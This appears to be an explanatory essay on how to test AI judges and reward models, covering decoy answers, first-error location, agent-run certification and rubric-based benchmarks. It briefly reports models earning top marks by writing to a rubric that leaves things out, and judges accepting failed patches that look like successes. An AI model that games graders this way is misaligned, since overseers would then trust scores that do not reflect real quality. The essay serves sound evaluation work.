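A judge that compares two responses can pick the better one by luck, or for a reason unrelated to the real fault in the other. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the causes of the French Revolution. A human reviewer preferred one response because the other contained historical errors. The judge chose the same response, but it called both factually correct and praised the structure of the one it chose.

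Researchers measured how often judges support a correct verdict with a flawed critique on HelpSteer3 by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with a human one. Among correct verdicts, the share with a flawed critique was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a judge with seven billion parameters. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human's main points, even if it noticed a real fault the human had missed. Still, on 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, comparing with a human critique was right 92% of the time, while asking Gemini directly whether a critique was sound was right only 73% of the time. Flawed critiques matter in practice because *R-Align* found that judges' reasons tracked the quality of trained policies better than their verdicts alone did.

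A decoy test can check a judge's reason for rejecting an answer by asking the judge to locate the error. Suppose the question is how long a pump that moves 12 litres a minute takes to empty a 240-litre tank that is three-quarters full.

| Step | True answer | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three-quarters of 240 is 180 litres. | Three-quarters of 240 is 160 litres. |
| 2 | 180 ÷ 12 = 15 | 160 ÷ 12 = 13.3 |
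| 3 | It takes 15 minutes. | It takes 13.3 minutes. |

The judge must choose the better response, identify the first wrong step in the other one and correct it. A judge that picks the true answer because it ends in a round number passes the ordinary test but fails this one. The judge has to find the first error because that error carries into every later step. This test is also much harder to pass by guessing. With ten steps per solution, a judge that guesses picks the right response half the time, but gets both the response and the first wrong step right only 5% of the time.

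*ProcessBench* tests a judge on one maths solution at a time. The judge names the first wrong step or says that there is none, and experts have already marked the first error, if any, in each solution. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that never reports an error scores zero.

Huang and colleagues planted factual errors and harmful statements at known positions in long texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. To control for the edit, they added a similar but correct or harmless statement at the same place in the true answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the texts got longer and was lowest when the error was in the middle. A Skywork reward model was less affected by length but did best on errors near the end. The judges only had to choose the better text, but a tester could use the same material and also ask them to identify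 the wrong sentence. Omissions have no position, so for those the judge would have to say what is missing.

### Long agent runs and proofs

When an AI agent takes hundreds of steps to fix a program, many approaches may work, and a successful run may include mistakes that the agent later corrected. Testers therefore usually define success by the result.

| Task | Decoy | How testers certify it |
|---|---|---|
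| Fixing a bug | A patch that fails the project's tests | Running the tests |
| Customer service | A run that leaves the wrong records in a database | Comparing the database with the correct one |
| Using a website | A run that doesn't complete the user's task | Expert review |
| Proof in ordinary language | A proof with a step that doesn't follow | Review by mathematicians |
| Formal proof | A valid proof of a slightly different statement | Comparing the statement with the original problem |

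Li (2026) found in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that, on coding tasks, judges accepted more of the failed patches when the agent that wrote them was more capable. Across eight versions of one agent system, the rank correlation between capability and wrongly accepted patches averaged 0.94. A better agent's failures probably look more like successes. A decoy set built from last year's agents would therefore overstate how well a judge performs on this year's agents.

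The certifying tests can also be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) describes precautions for agent tasks. The official checker must accept a reference solution, and it must accept some candidates and reject others. When its verdict contradicts the label the developers intended for a candidate, a person decides which is right. If the checker has accepted a wrong candidate, the developers remove it. A result-based checker can also ignore behaviour that matters to users. In Li's customer-service data, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignored. Which was right depends on whether customers would mind the habit.

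A flawed proof can end in a true theorem, so the conclusion doesn't show whether the proof is a decoy. Reviewers must also agree on how much detail a proof needs, because a step a specialist would skip may look like a gap to a student. The tester should state the expected level of detail in the prompt. Formal proofs avoid this problem, and the judge has only the formal statement to check.

### When a rubric or a user profile defines the right answer

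For writing, advice and questions of personal taste, a tester can write a rubric for what a good answer must do and treat the response that meets it as the true answer. Suppose a user with a bad knee who dislikes gyms asks how to get fit. The rubric might require low-impact outdoor exercise. A sensible weightlifting plan would then be a decoy, although it could be excellent advice for someone else.

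*Personalized RewardBench* uses 2,830 questions to test whether scorers can rank answers by a user's own criteria. For each question, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write a true answer guided by those criteria and a decoy instructed to avoid them. Human raters gave the true answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the decoys about 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best scorer, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the subject.

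The standard version of this test leaves the user's profile out of the scorer's input. Without information about the bad knee, the scorer can't identify why the weightlifting plan is wrong. It can still beat chance, because many users want the same things and the decoys are also slightly worse in general. Raters gave the true answers 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness and the decoys 4.3 to 4.6. The standard version therefore partly measures general quality. Ma and colleagues leave out the profile because existing reward models did worse with it added as raw text, but a tester who wants to measure personalisation should include it in some form.

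*Long-form RewardBench* uses rubrics for everything except maths. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and graded the texts against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the chosen text was clearly better than all three decoys. The best scorers got about 75%. Larger commercial models wrote many of the chosen texts, while smaller models wrote most of the decoys. The benchmark therefore needs a style-only check before anyone treats these scores as a measure of judging ability.

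Supporters of rubrics can argue that rubrics make such a test usable. Two people grading without a rubric may disagree because they value different things, and nobody can say which of them made a mistake. A rubric lets them discuss one criterion at a time. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the leading judges agreed with legal experts on individual rubric items with a kappa of about 0.72, which is fairly high. The judge the developers chose passed 66.3% of items, and the majority of experts passed 67.7%.

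Critics can object that a test based on a rubric measures agreement with whoever wrote the rubric. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for judges in court, showed GPT-5.2 the official rubrics before it answered, and all four AI judges gave its answers nearly perfect marks. The paper takes this as evidence that the AI judges can recognise an excellent answer. The result also shows that a model can get top marks by writing to the rubric, even if the rubric leaves out something important.

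A shared rubric doesn't remove the judges' own preferences. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer help beyond what the user asked for, judges agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.46). On one part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but by only 5.0 when Kimi K2.6 was. It came first with both judges, so its rank was more reliable than its margin. Using judges from several companies is only a partial fix, because their errors tend to overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Gemini models.

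The objection is strongest when one model writes the criteria and also grades the answers, as GPT-4o did for *Long-form RewardBench*. When GPT-4o later had to choose the best text without the rubric, it picked the one labelled best on only 57% of the writing items, so the results don't suggest that it simply rewarded its own taste. The labels therefore depend heavily on the criteria, and different criteria might have produced different labels.

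A tester can measure this dependence by asking a second person to write a rubric for the same prompts without seeing the first. Suppose the two rubrics favour the same response in 80% of pairs. A scorer that has learned only what the rubrics have in common would get about 90% on either one, since it would be right on the shared pairs and on half of the others. A scorer that gets 98% on the first rubric and 82% on the second has mostly learned the first writer's preferences. For personal advice, the developer may want this, provided the user wrote the first rubric.
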